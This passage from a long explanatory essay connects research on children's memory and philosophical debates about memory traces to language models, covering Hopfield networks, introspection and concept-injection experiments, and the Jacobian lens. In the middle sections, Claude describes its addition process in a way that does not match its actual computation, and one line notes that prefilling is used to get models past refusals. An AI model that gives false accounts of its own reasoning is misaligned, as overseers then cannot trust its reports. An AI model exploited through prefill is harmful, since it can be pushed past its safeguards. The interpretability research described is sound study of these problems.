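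Simcock and Hayne tested the children's memory six months or a year later. Many of the children could pick out the right toys in photographs and show how to work the machine, but they said much less about it. By then they knew many more of the words they needed, yet no child described the event with a word the child had not known when it happened. Simcock and Hayne concluded that the children could not translate their preverbal memories into language.

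This is probably not true in general. An adult who sees an unfamiliar grey bird by a river on Monday and learns the word "heron" on Tuesday can easily say that she saw a heron on Monday. She had other words for the bird at the time, but she recognises it as a heron because she remembers its shape. Any barrier of this kind probably exists only in young children or under certain conditions. If it were general, it would cast serious doubt on Ballard's account, because he described in writing what he said he had thought before he knew any English.

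The absence of new words also means little unless the children had many chances to use them. Two-year-olds say little about the past, and a child who knows the word "handle" may not think to mention the handle to a visitor.

In "Fragile but Real", Gwynn Morris and Lynne Baker-Ward (2007) gave children a better chance to put an earlier memory into words. Two-year-olds who didn't know the name of a colour learned that a bubble machine worked only when they used that colour. They learned colour names over the following weeks, and when they returned to the machine, some used the new word to say which colour had made it work. Most did not, and a child who knows only a few colour names will sometimes be right by luck. But unless all the children who succeeded were guessing, children can sometimes describe an event in words they learned after it. Standing in front of the machine may have prompted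 memories that an interviewer's question alone would not.

Jack, Simcock and Hayne (2012) found that about a fifth of children could still describe the shrinking machine after six years, including two who had been under three when they saw it. Early memories can evidently last that long, though most of these children reported nothing to the interviewers.

The wordless tests also may not have measured memory of the event itself. A child who works the machine correctly may remember only how it works, just as the rat knows what the lever does. This memory is probably more than a skill, because adults with amnesia can learn new skills but do badly at copying a sequence of actions they saw earlier. But the children might remember only the fact that the machine shrinks toys, and have forgotten the afternoon when they learned it.

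### Telling a missing memory from a missing claim

Suppose that 40% of a group of children describe an event when somebody asks. Let *m* be the proportion who remember it, *v* the chance that a child who remembers will describe it, and *f* the chance that a child who does not remember will give the same description anyway, by guessing or because a parent mentioned it. The proportion who describe the event is then

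*R* = *m* × *v* + (1 − *m*) × *f*

If nobody gives the description without remembering, *f* is zero. The result of 40% could then mean that 40% of the children remember and all of them say so, or that 80% remember and half of them say so. Asking more children gives a more accurate value for *R*, but it cannot separate *m* from *v*. For infants who cannot speak, *v* is zero, so *R* would be zero even if all of them remembered the event.

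A better test needs a separate estimate of *m*, from something the child does without words. Simcock and Hayne partly did this by using photographs and the machine itself. The test also needs a group of children who were never at the event, to show how often a child who remembers nothing would do or say the same things. To distinguish memory for the event from memory for a fact, the wordless test should cover details that happened only once, served no purpose at the time, and could not be worked out from the objects.

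Suppose a puppet drops a whisk and then rings a bell in front of half of a group of two-year-olds, and does the same things in the opposite order for the other half. Neither action has to come first, and nobody mentions the order again. Six months later, an experimenter gives each child the puppet, the whisk and the bell, and invites the child to show what happened. If the children tended to reproduce the order they had seen, they would have retained something about that event, because guessing would produce similar results in both groups.

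The same study could test whether children can put a non-verbal memory into words. Between the two visits, the experimenters would teach half the children the word "whisk", using other whisks and without mentioning the puppet. At the second visit, before showing each child the objects, they would ask what the puppet had dropped. If children can translate the memory, then among those taught the word, the ones who saw the event should say "whisk" more often than the ones who never met the puppet. If they do not, but can still act out the event correctly, that would be good evidence that they have a memory they cannot put into words. It would still not show whether a child felt she was back in the room with the puppet. People usually settle that by asking, but a child who says "I remember the whisk" may have learned to say so from her mother.

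## Memory in neural networks, and their claims to remember

Language models learn to write "I remember" from text in which people describe their own pasts, so the words alone are poor evidence that a model remembers anything. On Martin and Deutscher's causal theory of memory, the claim could be true only if an earlier experience left a trace that helps produce the later recall. Networks keep something from what they process, and researchers can inspect all of it. Whether any of it counts as a trace depends partly on an older dispute about whether people need stored copies to remember.

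### Whether remembering needs a stored copy

Wittgenstein doubted that anything must be stored in the nervous system for a person to remember. In remarks from 1946–47, which his editors printed as sections 608 to 610 of *Zettel*, he gives the example of recognising a man he saw years ago and remembering his name. He imagines plants whose seeds always grow into the same kind of plant as their parent, although nothing in the structure of a seed corresponds to the plant. To predict what will grow, a botanist would have to know where the seed came from.

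Moyal-Sharrock (2009), in *Wittgenstein and the Memory Debate*, stresses that Wittgenstein denied that a brain state has to match a memory part by part, not that people need their brains to remember. Suppose that hearing "God Save the King" changes an area of a woman's brain, and that destroying this area would stop her remembering the occasion. Wittgenstein saw no reason to conclude that the altered area represents "God Save the King" better than "Rule, Britannia". That seems right, since removing a fuse will stop a radio from playing a symphony, but the fuse does not represent the symphony. His view would be harder to defend if every tune altered the area differently and these differences determined which tune she later hummed.

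Moyal-Sharrock also cites Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker (2003), who argue that to remember something is to retain an ability. They say that a copy of a poem can be stored in a filing cabinet, but the ability to recite it can't be stored anywhere. A person can, however, retain the neural structures on which the ability depends. Bennett and Hacker therefore accept that something lasting in the brain helps to cause remembering, and deny only that it is a stored memory. Wittgenstein went further and asked why there should not be a natural law that connects the first and last states of a system but does not cover the states in between. Moyal-Sharrock gives ambition that makes someone lonely as an example of a cause without a physiological link. But there are presumably many links between the two, such as cancelled dinners and unanswered letters.

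Malcolm argued at length against the idea of memory traces in *Memory and Mind* (1977). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)*, he argued that it makes no sense to say two things share a structure until someone supplies a key specifying the parts of each and how they correspond. Without a key, nobody can say whether a Beethoven quartet has the same structure as *The Brothers Karamazov*. Malcolm thought no satisfactory key could exist for brains and experiences. For example, a man's wanting to catch a bus might consist in running out of the house, phoning the bus company, or calmly finishing breakfast because he has looked up the time. These cases have no common set of parts to match with parts of a brain state.

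According to *Review of Memory and Mind, by Norman Malcolm* (1978), Malcolm also argued that putting a trace between an experience and a memory explains nothing, because we then have to connect the experience with the trace and the trace with the memory. The same could be said of a gramophone record, yet people learned a great deal by finding out how a voice cuts a groove and how the groove moves a needle, even though this replaced one connection with two.

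Martin and Deutscher's story of Kent is a more serious problem for Malcolm. Kent forgot his accident completely, and could describe it again only because Gray told him about it. A second man might also be unable to recall his accident until Gray's description jogged his memory. Neither man could describe his accident before Gray spoke, and both could afterwards. The obvious difference is what remained in each of them before Gray spoke. Malcolm could say that the second man had retained an ability while Kent acquired a new one, but neither could use the ability beforehand, so something else must distinguish them. If the second man goes on to supply correct details that Gray left out, whatever remained in him must also have depended on those details. This dependence is much of what Martin and Deutscher meant by a structural analogue.

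The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Wittgensteinian arguments against traces often assume that each memory has its own trace, like a page in a file. Many theorists now think one set of connections holds many memories at once. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how this is possible.

### Two patterns in one set of connections

The American physicist John Hopfield described this kind of network in 1982. Take eight units, each of which has the value 1 or −1, and connect every unit to every other. The network will store two patterns:

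A = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)

B = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1)

Storing a pattern changes the weight of every connection. If two units have the same value in the pattern, the weight between them goes up by 1, and if they have different values, it goes down by 1. For units *i* and *j*, the weight after storing both patterns is

*w*ᵢⱼ = *A*ᵢ*A*ⱼ + *B*ᵢ*B*ⱼ

The table of all the products *A*ᵢ*A*ⱼ is called the outer product of A with itself, so the weights are the sum of two outer products. The diagonal is set to zero, so no unit connects to itself.

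To recall a pattern, each unit multiplies the value of every other unit by the weight between them, adds up the results, and takes the value 1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. Suppose the network starts with (−1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), which is pattern A with the first unit wrong. The table shows what the first unit receives from the others.

| Other unit | Change from storing A | Change from storing B | Weight | Current value | Weight × value |
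|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 7 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

The total is 6, so the first unit changes to 1. The other units' totals have the same signs as their current values, so those units do not change, and one update restores pattern A. The same weights restore pattern B if its first unit is wrong. The first unit's total is again 6, and it comes from the same three connections, to units 3, 6 and 8.

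The network completes a pattern without using words, and its output contains no claim to have met the pattern before. Nothing in the network reads the stored weights, and the units only respond to their inputs. This helps to answer Gianfranco Dalla Barba's objection, which Moyal-Sharrock endorses, that a trace would need a little person inside the head to interpret it. But Dalla Barba also points out that a trace exists in the present and does not by itself indicate that something is past. That is true of the network, which restores A without representing A as something that happened earlier. It models how a trace could work, but it is not an example of episodic memory.

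Malcolm's demand for a key is easy to meet here, because the rule for storing patterns determines exactly how the weights depend on them. If the first unit of A had been −1, storing A would have changed seven weights in the opposite direction. Malcolm could object that the patterns are already divided into eight parts, unlike a desire to catch a bus. But Martin and Deutscher only need some differences in what a person experienced to produce corresponding differences in the trace, which doesn't require dividing every experience into basic parts. For example, a child who sees a blue door on a pigsty ends up in a different state from one who sees a red door.

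Wittgenstein's seed also applies to the network in a limited way. The mirror image of A, with every value reversed, would have changed the weights in the same way as A, because two reversed signs cancel when multiplied. Someone who examined the weights could therefore work out that the network had stored A or its mirror image, but would need to know the network's history to tell which. The network will settle into the mirror image if it starts close enough to it, although nobody stored that pattern.

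### Whether the stored patterns are separate causes

In "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that networks like this conflict with the way people ordinarily explain one another. A woman might have good reason to go to her office both to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, yet go for only one of these reasons. Explaining her trip this way assumes that her beliefs and desires are separate states, so that one can cause what she does while another does not. They called this assumption *propositional modularity*.

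Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small network to judge whether sentences such as "Dogs have fur" were true. The same weights contributed to every answer, so no part of the network stored any one sentence alone. When they trained another network on the same sentences plus one more, its weights differed throughout from those of the first. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask which stored belief caused a particular answer. They argued that if human memory works the same way, people do not have beliefs or memories as we ordinarily understand them.

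The Hopfield network supports this argument less than it first seems to, because recalling pattern A required storing A but not B. The three connections that restore A's first unit each owe half of their weight to A and half to B, so none belongs to A alone. But if the network had stored only A, the total reaching that unit would have been 7, enough to correct it. If it had stored only B, the total would have been −1, so the unit would have stayed wrong and the network would eventually have settled into the mirror image of B. Likewise, recalling B required storing B but not A.

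A bank account is a better example of what Ramsey, Stich and Garon had in mind. If two aunts each pay £50 into a boy's account and he spends £50 of it on a bicycle, no fact determines which aunt's money paid for it. The network is different because A and B changed its weights in different ways, so its response to a starting pattern that resembles A depends mainly on the changes made by A.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon could answer that this comparison separates two past events, storing A and storing B, rather than two states that exist in the network now. That is a fair point about belief, since they were asking whether a belief is a separate cause. But for memory, Martin and Deutscher require only a state that the experience helped produce, and several experiences can help produce one state.

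The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a different reply, based on work by Gerard O'Brien (1991). The weights store all the memories jointly, but when the network recalls one, its activity forms a separate and explicit pattern. Once the network settles into A, its units display A and not B. Ramsey, Stich and Garon anticipated this sort of reply and pointed out that beliefs last while nobody is thinking about them, as Kai's belief about snails did, whereas patterns of activity do not. O'Brien's reply therefore works for a passing recollection but does not show that what remains between recollections has separate parts. Gottfried Vosgerau (2010) holds that only the recollection has content and the inactive trace has none, so he would not expect to find separate parts in the trace.

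The philosopher Sarah Robins raises a related problem for the causal theory, arguing that if every experience adjusts the same connections, nothing about the trace singles out the event a person is remembering. Comparing what would happen with and without each pattern does single one out in the Hopfield network, but this will not always work. Suppose a man has eaten dinner with his brother on hundreds of Fridays, and his memory settles on a typical dinner that matches none of them exactly. Removing the effects of any one Friday would make almost no difference. He has retained what their dinners are like, but he is not remembering a particular dinner. Giving every dinner its own trace would not entirely solve this problem, because people often fill in a memory of one event with material from others, as the Stanford entry explains.

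A memory trace can therefore meet the causal condition on remembering even if it has no location of its own, as long as the experience lastingly changed the connections and that change helps explain the details of the recall. This is harder to establish in a brain or a large language model than in a network of eight units, because it is difficult to remove the effects of one experience and run the system again.

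### What a language model could mean by "I remember reading that"

If a user mentions an article about herons and a language model replies, "I remember reading that," the information could have reached the model in several ways.

What the user mentioned may be in the model's weights. If it is a well-known fact, the model probably learned it from thousands of training texts, and removing any one of them would make no noticeable difference. This is like the man's knowledge of his Friday dinners. The model has retained the fact, but there is no particular occasion of reading it to remember.

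By contrast, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2021 that the language model GPT-2 could reproduce some passages that occurred in only one of its training documents. It almost certainly could not have done so without that document, so one exposure left a specific and lasting effect. Whether predicting the words and having one's weights adjusted counts as *reading* depends partly on how we use the word. But even if it does, the model may write "I remember reading that" because people often say this when someone mentions an interesting article. A user could test this by inventing an article. If the model also claims to remember that one, its claims do not depend on what it has read, and it resembles the patient who says he had dinner with his brother because he usually did.

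The article may instead be in the current text because the user pasted it into the conversation earlier. In that case, the model processed one particular article at one particular time. Software usually keeps some of the numbers that the model computed for each earlier token in a *key–value cache*, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. These numbers are a lasting effect of processing the article, and they help produce the later answer. The claim is most likely to be true in this case, although one could object that the article is still available to the model, and that a person looking at an open page isn't remembering it.

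The cache raises another difficulty, because software can delete it and recompute it from the saved conversation, and the model will go on exactly as before apart from tiny rounding errors. In that case, none of its later answers depend on a state left by the original processing. The model has learned about the article again from the saved text, much as Kent learned about the accident again from Gray. The same answer can thus come from a retained state or from the text, and we can't tell which from the model's words.

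The information may also come from notes that some assistants save in a file about their conversations and add to the text of later ones. A note might record that the user shared an article about herons in May. A model that writes "I remember reading that" because of this note is roughly like the man who knows from his parents that he once visited the CN Tower. The model also has to process the note as text, so the note is more like the formulae burned into the student's palm than like Martin and Deutscher's metal box, which its owners never had to consult.

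To be true, a model's claim to remember reading something would probably have to depend on one of these kinds of retention in the right way, and users can rarely check whether it does. Researchers have tried to check a simpler kind of claim, in which a model describes what it was doing a moment earlier.

### How a model said it had added 36 and 59

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined such a claim in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it gave the correct answer, 95, without writing out any steps. To find out how it did this, they built a substitute for parts of the model from components that were easier to interpret, and traced which components influenced the answer.

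Lindsey and colleagues found that the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

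The likely explanation is that the model learned to add and learned to describe adding from different evidence. Training rewarded it for predicting correct sums, by whatever calculation worked, and for predicting what people write when they explain sums, but nothing forced its explanations to match its calculations. People can make similar mistakes. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position.

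This case study covered only one addition, so it doesn't show how often the model's explanations are correct. The substitute components also only approximate the original model and might miss part of its calculation. A defender of the model could add that "How did you get that?" is ambiguous. A teacher who asks a pupil this often wants a method that justifies the answer, and the school method does justify 95. Read this way, the reply is a good justification worded as a report about the past, although taken literally it is a false claim about what the model did.

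The case also leaves open the possibility that some of a model's claims about its past depend on its earlier states. Researchers can test whether a claim does by altering the earlier state and seeing whether the claim changes.

### How a planted concept made an inserted word seem intended

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026, first released in 2025) used this method on several Claude models. The model reads a sentence and has to say the word that comes to mind. Before it answers, the experimenter inserts a randomly chosen word, such as "bread", as though the model had said it, which developers call *prefilling* a response. The experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say "bread" or said it by accident. The model typically replies, correctly, that it did not mean to say it.

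To plant a concept, Lindsey first recorded the model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average of its activations for similar requests about other words. What remains is a list of numbers, *v*, that roughly represents bread. He then ran the conversation again, replacing the activation *h* at each token of the original sentence with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

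where α sets how strong the addition is. The written conversation was exactly the same as before. But now the model often accepted "bread" as its own and invented a reason for having said it.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and inserted words. Planting the matching concept clearly reduced how often the model called the word an accident, as long as he planted it slightly past the middle layer. He plots the size of the reduction but gives no single success rate for this experiment in the main text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many other models showed smaller ones.

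Two controls make the result more convincing. Planting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone was not enough. Planting "bread" *after* the inserted word, while the experimenter was asking about it, did not work either, so the model seems to rely on its activations from before the word appeared. Lindsey also asked the model to copy out the original sentence, to check that the planted concept had not replaced what the model read.

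Ordinary conversation cannot provide this kind of evidence. Normally the text determines a model's earlier activations, so the model will give the same answer whether it uses what it computed earlier or works out from the text what it would have said. The planted concept was in the activations but not in the text, so the model could not have found it by starting again from the text.

Lindsey suggests that the model may compare the word in its reply with the word that its earlier activations had made likely. An attention head, a part of a layer that fetches information from earlier tokens, could make this comparison by responding when the two words match. This check would be useful outside the laboratory, because people sometimes prefill a model's responses to get it to do things it would otherwise refuse.

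It is less clear whether this is memory of an intention. The claim "I meant to say bread" implies that a plan to say the word produced it. If the planted concept made "bread" a likely reply, there was arguably something like a plan, though Lindsey had put it there. But the plan did not produce the word, because Lindsey inserted that too. So the model's claim is at least partly false, even though it depends on an earlier state. Loftus and Pickrell's volunteers were in a similar position when they sincerely claimed to remember getting lost in a shopping mall.

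The model might instead be judging something simpler than what it planned, such as whether "bread" fits the sentence. If the sentence had been about a bakery, the model might have accepted "bread" as a natural reply. The planted concept may have made the original sentence seem similarly connected with bread. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, just as people can repeat a remark accurately while reading too much into it. Lindsey allows that the model might draw on anything from the bare text to a fully formed intention, and his experiment does not settle which.

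2026 studies of prefilling show how important it is to control for clues in the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that researchers had written the openings of half its responses, and asked it to look for unnatural phrasing or a sudden change of style. A model could pass such a test by recognising its usual style, much as a novelist can spot a sentence added by an editor without remembering writing the sentences around it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts that ask a model to rewrite a passage in its own style while keeping the same position. Inserting the rewritten text should make style a less useful clue.

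### Reports of injected thoughts

The best-known figure from Lindsey's study, a success rate of about 20%, comes from a different experiment. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the 20% rate with the best choice of layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released Claude models never reported one.

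A correct report is therefore strong evidence that Lindsey had injected something, but the lack of one tells us very little. If he injected a concept on half of the trials, the probability of an injection after the model fails to report it correctly is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

This is only slightly below the 50% we started with. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. The concept also stayed in place while the model answered, so the experiment tests reports of a present state more than memory.

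In 2026, other researchers repeated the injected-thoughts experiment with models whose weights are publicly available. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models' success depended heavily on the layer:

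| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Also named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |

When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its wrong guesses generally had little to do with the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then name the concept by other means, such as the injection making them more likely to mention it. Qwen named the concept much less often when they stopped the injection before it began its answer. So a model's ability to report accurately what was in its activations may depend heavily on the concept still being there when it answers.

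Even Qwen's reports that something had happened need careful controls. With injections at one of the layers where it did well, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald think Qwen did detect some injections, because at such layers it reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed to any of these absurd suggestions.

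*Latent Introspection* (2026) comes closer to testing memory. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then asked about it later, so any remaining trace had to come from the first turn's cache. They found signs of detection in the probabilities the model gave to different answers, and found such signs in two larger models too. But the signs weakened in the final layer, so a model may retain evidence of the injection that hardly affects its answer. Similarly, the children could work the shrinking machine but said little about it, although a detectable effect in a model is not enough to show that it remembers an event.

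Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models detect. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these concepts as injected thoughts. When asked to choose between an injection, a manipulation of the prompt and neither, the models could not reliably tell them apart. They may therefore be responding to anything unusual, rather than to injections specifically. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original experiment does not show that models can observe their own states, but they do not conclude that models cannot.

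They also re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers have calculated from its activations. A simple program given only the initial numbers representing the words, before the model's layers had processed them, predicted the labels at least as well. When the labels no longer matched the meaning of the text, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. Its earlier success could therefore have come from reading the text, without any access to its own states.

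Neither Lederman and Mahowald nor Singh and colleagues repeated Lindsey's experiment with the inserted word, but their criticisms suggest a way to improve it. An experimenter could plant the concept of bread as before, but ask the model to name a colour, and then insert "bread" as its reply. The concept would be present in the earlier activations, but the model would probably not have been about to produce the word "bread". The experimenter could check this by measuring the probability the model gave to "bread" just before the insertion. If the model accepted the word as often as it did when any reply was allowed, it would apparently be responding only to the presence of the concept. If it accepted the word only when its earlier activations had made "bread" a likely reply, that would be better evidence that it had retained something about what it was going to produce.

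## Wordless states inside language models

The activations inside a language model are lists of numbers, not words. If thought counted as non-verbal whenever its vehicle was not a word, any thinking a network did would be non-verbal, and there would be nothing to investigate.

Inner speech is verbal even though brains, like language models, have no literal words inside them. When someone silently says "six" while adding, the brain activity counts as verbal because it encodes a particular English word. A German speaker doing the same sum would use a different word. By this standard, an activation in a language model would be verbal if it encoded the word "spider", and non-verbal if it encoded only information about spiders.

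Whether an activation is verbalizable is a separate question. A model might solve a riddle and name the animal even if the state it used represented the animal rather than the word. It might also use information that it can't report. To find non-verbal thought in a network, researchers therefore need to know both what a state does inside the network and what the model can report about it.

### The Jacobian lens

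Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for verbalizable states in several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, ranks words by how strongly an activation from the middle of the network disposes the model to say them, now or later.

The first step is to work out how a small change in the activation would affect the final layer. If raising one number in the activation by 0.01 would raise a number in the final layer by 0.02, the slope is 2. A table of these slopes for every such pair of numbers is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues calculate the slopes for the token where the activation occurs and for all later tokens, because a state may influence a word that the model produces much later.

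They then average the slopes over many tokens and 1,000 texts. For layer ℓ, this gives

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

where *t* is the token at which the activation *h* occurs and *t*′ is the same token or a later one. The averaging matters because a state does different things in different texts. A state about France may make "Paris" more likely when the question is about capitals and "euro" when it is about money. Averaging should remove most of these special uses and leave a general tendency to talk about France.

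The last step multiplies an activation by this average table and converts the result into words in the way the model does at its final layer:

lens(*h*ℓ) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ℓ*h*ℓ))

Here *W* contains the weights for every token in the vocabulary, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities.

The toy model that completed "The river lies" shows why the table is needed. Its weights were (1, 0) for "north", (0, 1) for "east" and (−1, 1) for "south". Suppose a middle layer computes the activation (1, 3), and later layers, on average, swap the two numbers. Applying the weights directly to (1, 3) gives scores of 1, 3 and 2, so the state seems to favour "east". Multiplying by *J* first turns the activation into (3, 1), which gives scores of 3, 1 and −2 and favours "north". An older method, the logit lens, omits this multiplication. It works well near the end of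 a network but often gives unintelligible lists in earlier layers.

The lens also gives every token its own direction in activation space, such as a "spider" direction. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. At least 90% of the variance in the model's activations lies outside the J-space. The lens shows almost nothing meaningful in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly shows the next word.

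### A result held in mind

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers where its readings are useful, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers, it showed the rest of "crookedly". When the researchers repeated such tests without telling the model to think about anything, the lens almost never showed the target words.

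So the model carried out a calculation that left no sign in its text. But the experiment doesn't show that the state behind "nine" helped to produce "seven", because a by-product of the calculation could also appear on the list.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by changing such states. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. Using the lens, they found "spider", which occurs in neither the question nor the answer. They then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 such problems, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

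Swapping the animals worked only in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, by about 17% of the network's depth. This would be expected if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has. It makes it less likely that the "ant" direction contains some of "six", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer rather than the animal.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They found directions for concepts such as China without using the lens, by averaging activations from varied texts that implied China. They then divided each direction into a part that lay in the J-space, typically 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Across 90 problems, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they also prevented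 the swap from affecting the J-space indirectly. For these problems, at least, the answers depended mostly on the states that the model could most easily put into words.

### Spanish without "Spanish"

The model does not always use the J-space in this way. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, and swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another. When they swapped Spanish for French on a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it gave the old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected an inserted French sentence.

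The lens found "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, although the model evidently didn't need that state to write Spanish. A word on the list therefore shows that a state is present, but the model may not be using it for the task.

The researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could still use the Spanish words in the passage. The result therefore doesn't show that a second, non-verbal representation of Spanish kept the model writing in that language. Continuing a text in the same language may not require any state that represents the language as a whole.

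A test with line lengths avoids this difficulty because the researchers made the swap at every token. A model that continues a text with regular line breaks has to keep track of how long the lines are. When Sonnet 4.5 continued such a text, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared on the list, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The swap also changed the answer from F to S when they asked for the first letter of the number. The results were similar across eleven passages.

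The model seems to use one representation of line length when it writes and to produce another, which it can put into words, when a question calls for it. The first is a better candidate for a non-verbal representation than anything in the Spanish test, but it is less clearly a *thought*. An experienced typist also feels the end of a line approaching without counting letters, and most people would call that part of knowing how to type.

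### Trying not to think or say something

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar when they told Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence about the painting *without* thinking about a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Across 40 concepts, the forbidden concept reached the lens's top five at some point in nearly every trial.

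"Damn" also reached the top five in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" did so in 93%. Neither ever appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. In a version of the model trained only to predict text, and not as an assistant, the figures were 30% and 17%.

This looks as though the assistant notices its own failure, but Gurnee and colleagues offer that reading only tentatively, since the words might be a response to the instruction. It is hard to tell from their results which reading is right, because the model almost always failed, leaving hardly any successes for comparison. If "damn" appeared just as often when the model kept the bridge out of its activations, it could not be a sign of noticing failure.

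A different test came out of discussions with the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whom Anthropic had invited to comment on the work. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France without naming it. The model had to name the implied country in one version of the task and a different country in the other. Deleting the "France" direction from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both versions. Deleting it from earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it wrongly say "France" about five times as often when it had to name a different country.

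That second effect is informative because the lens selects states that tend to make a model output a word, yet removing such a state made the model output the word more. In the earlier layers, then, the state can't have been just a tendency to output "France" later. The model apparently needed some record of which country to avoid.

### What the model loses without these states

Gurnee and colleagues also removed most of the J-space's contents at once. They deleted the ten strongest word directions at every token through a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on problems like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. The model still judged whether a text was positive or negative, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before.

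Deleting the states hurt the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The written steps presumably served some of the same functions as the deleted states.

This is roughly the reverse of what happened to S.A. and G.S., the two men with severe aphasia, who could still discover rules after losing most of their grammar. Deleting the J-space left the model able to write grammatical sentences but removed much of its reasoning, along with information such as which animal the question was about. The J-space therefore isn't a counterpart of the brain's language network. Both findings show that fluent language and reasoning can be separated.

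### Whether the model is thinking in words

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these silent states to the way some people think in words. The lens can only produce lists of words, so its output makes the comparison natural but doesn't show that the states themselves are verbal.

Some results suggest that the states carry concepts rather than English words. In one test, the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Replacing the directions for these words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long". The model might have found an English word and translated it, or it might equally have used a state about size that both languages share and that happens to lie closest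 to the English word. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, warns in his commentary that English words may also rank higher for uninteresting reasons, such as being more common in the training data.

#### Concepts without a word of their own

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so it can directly find only concepts with single-token names. "Photosynthesis" takes several tokens in Claude's vocabulary, and the closest the lens got was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second lens covering about 12,700 common words, by averaging the model's activations just before each word. They tried both lenses on 126 problems in which the unspoken step had a name of one to four tokens. The original lens did much worse as the names got longer, while the new one did about equally well at every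 length, so the model had been reasoning with states that the original lens mostly missed.

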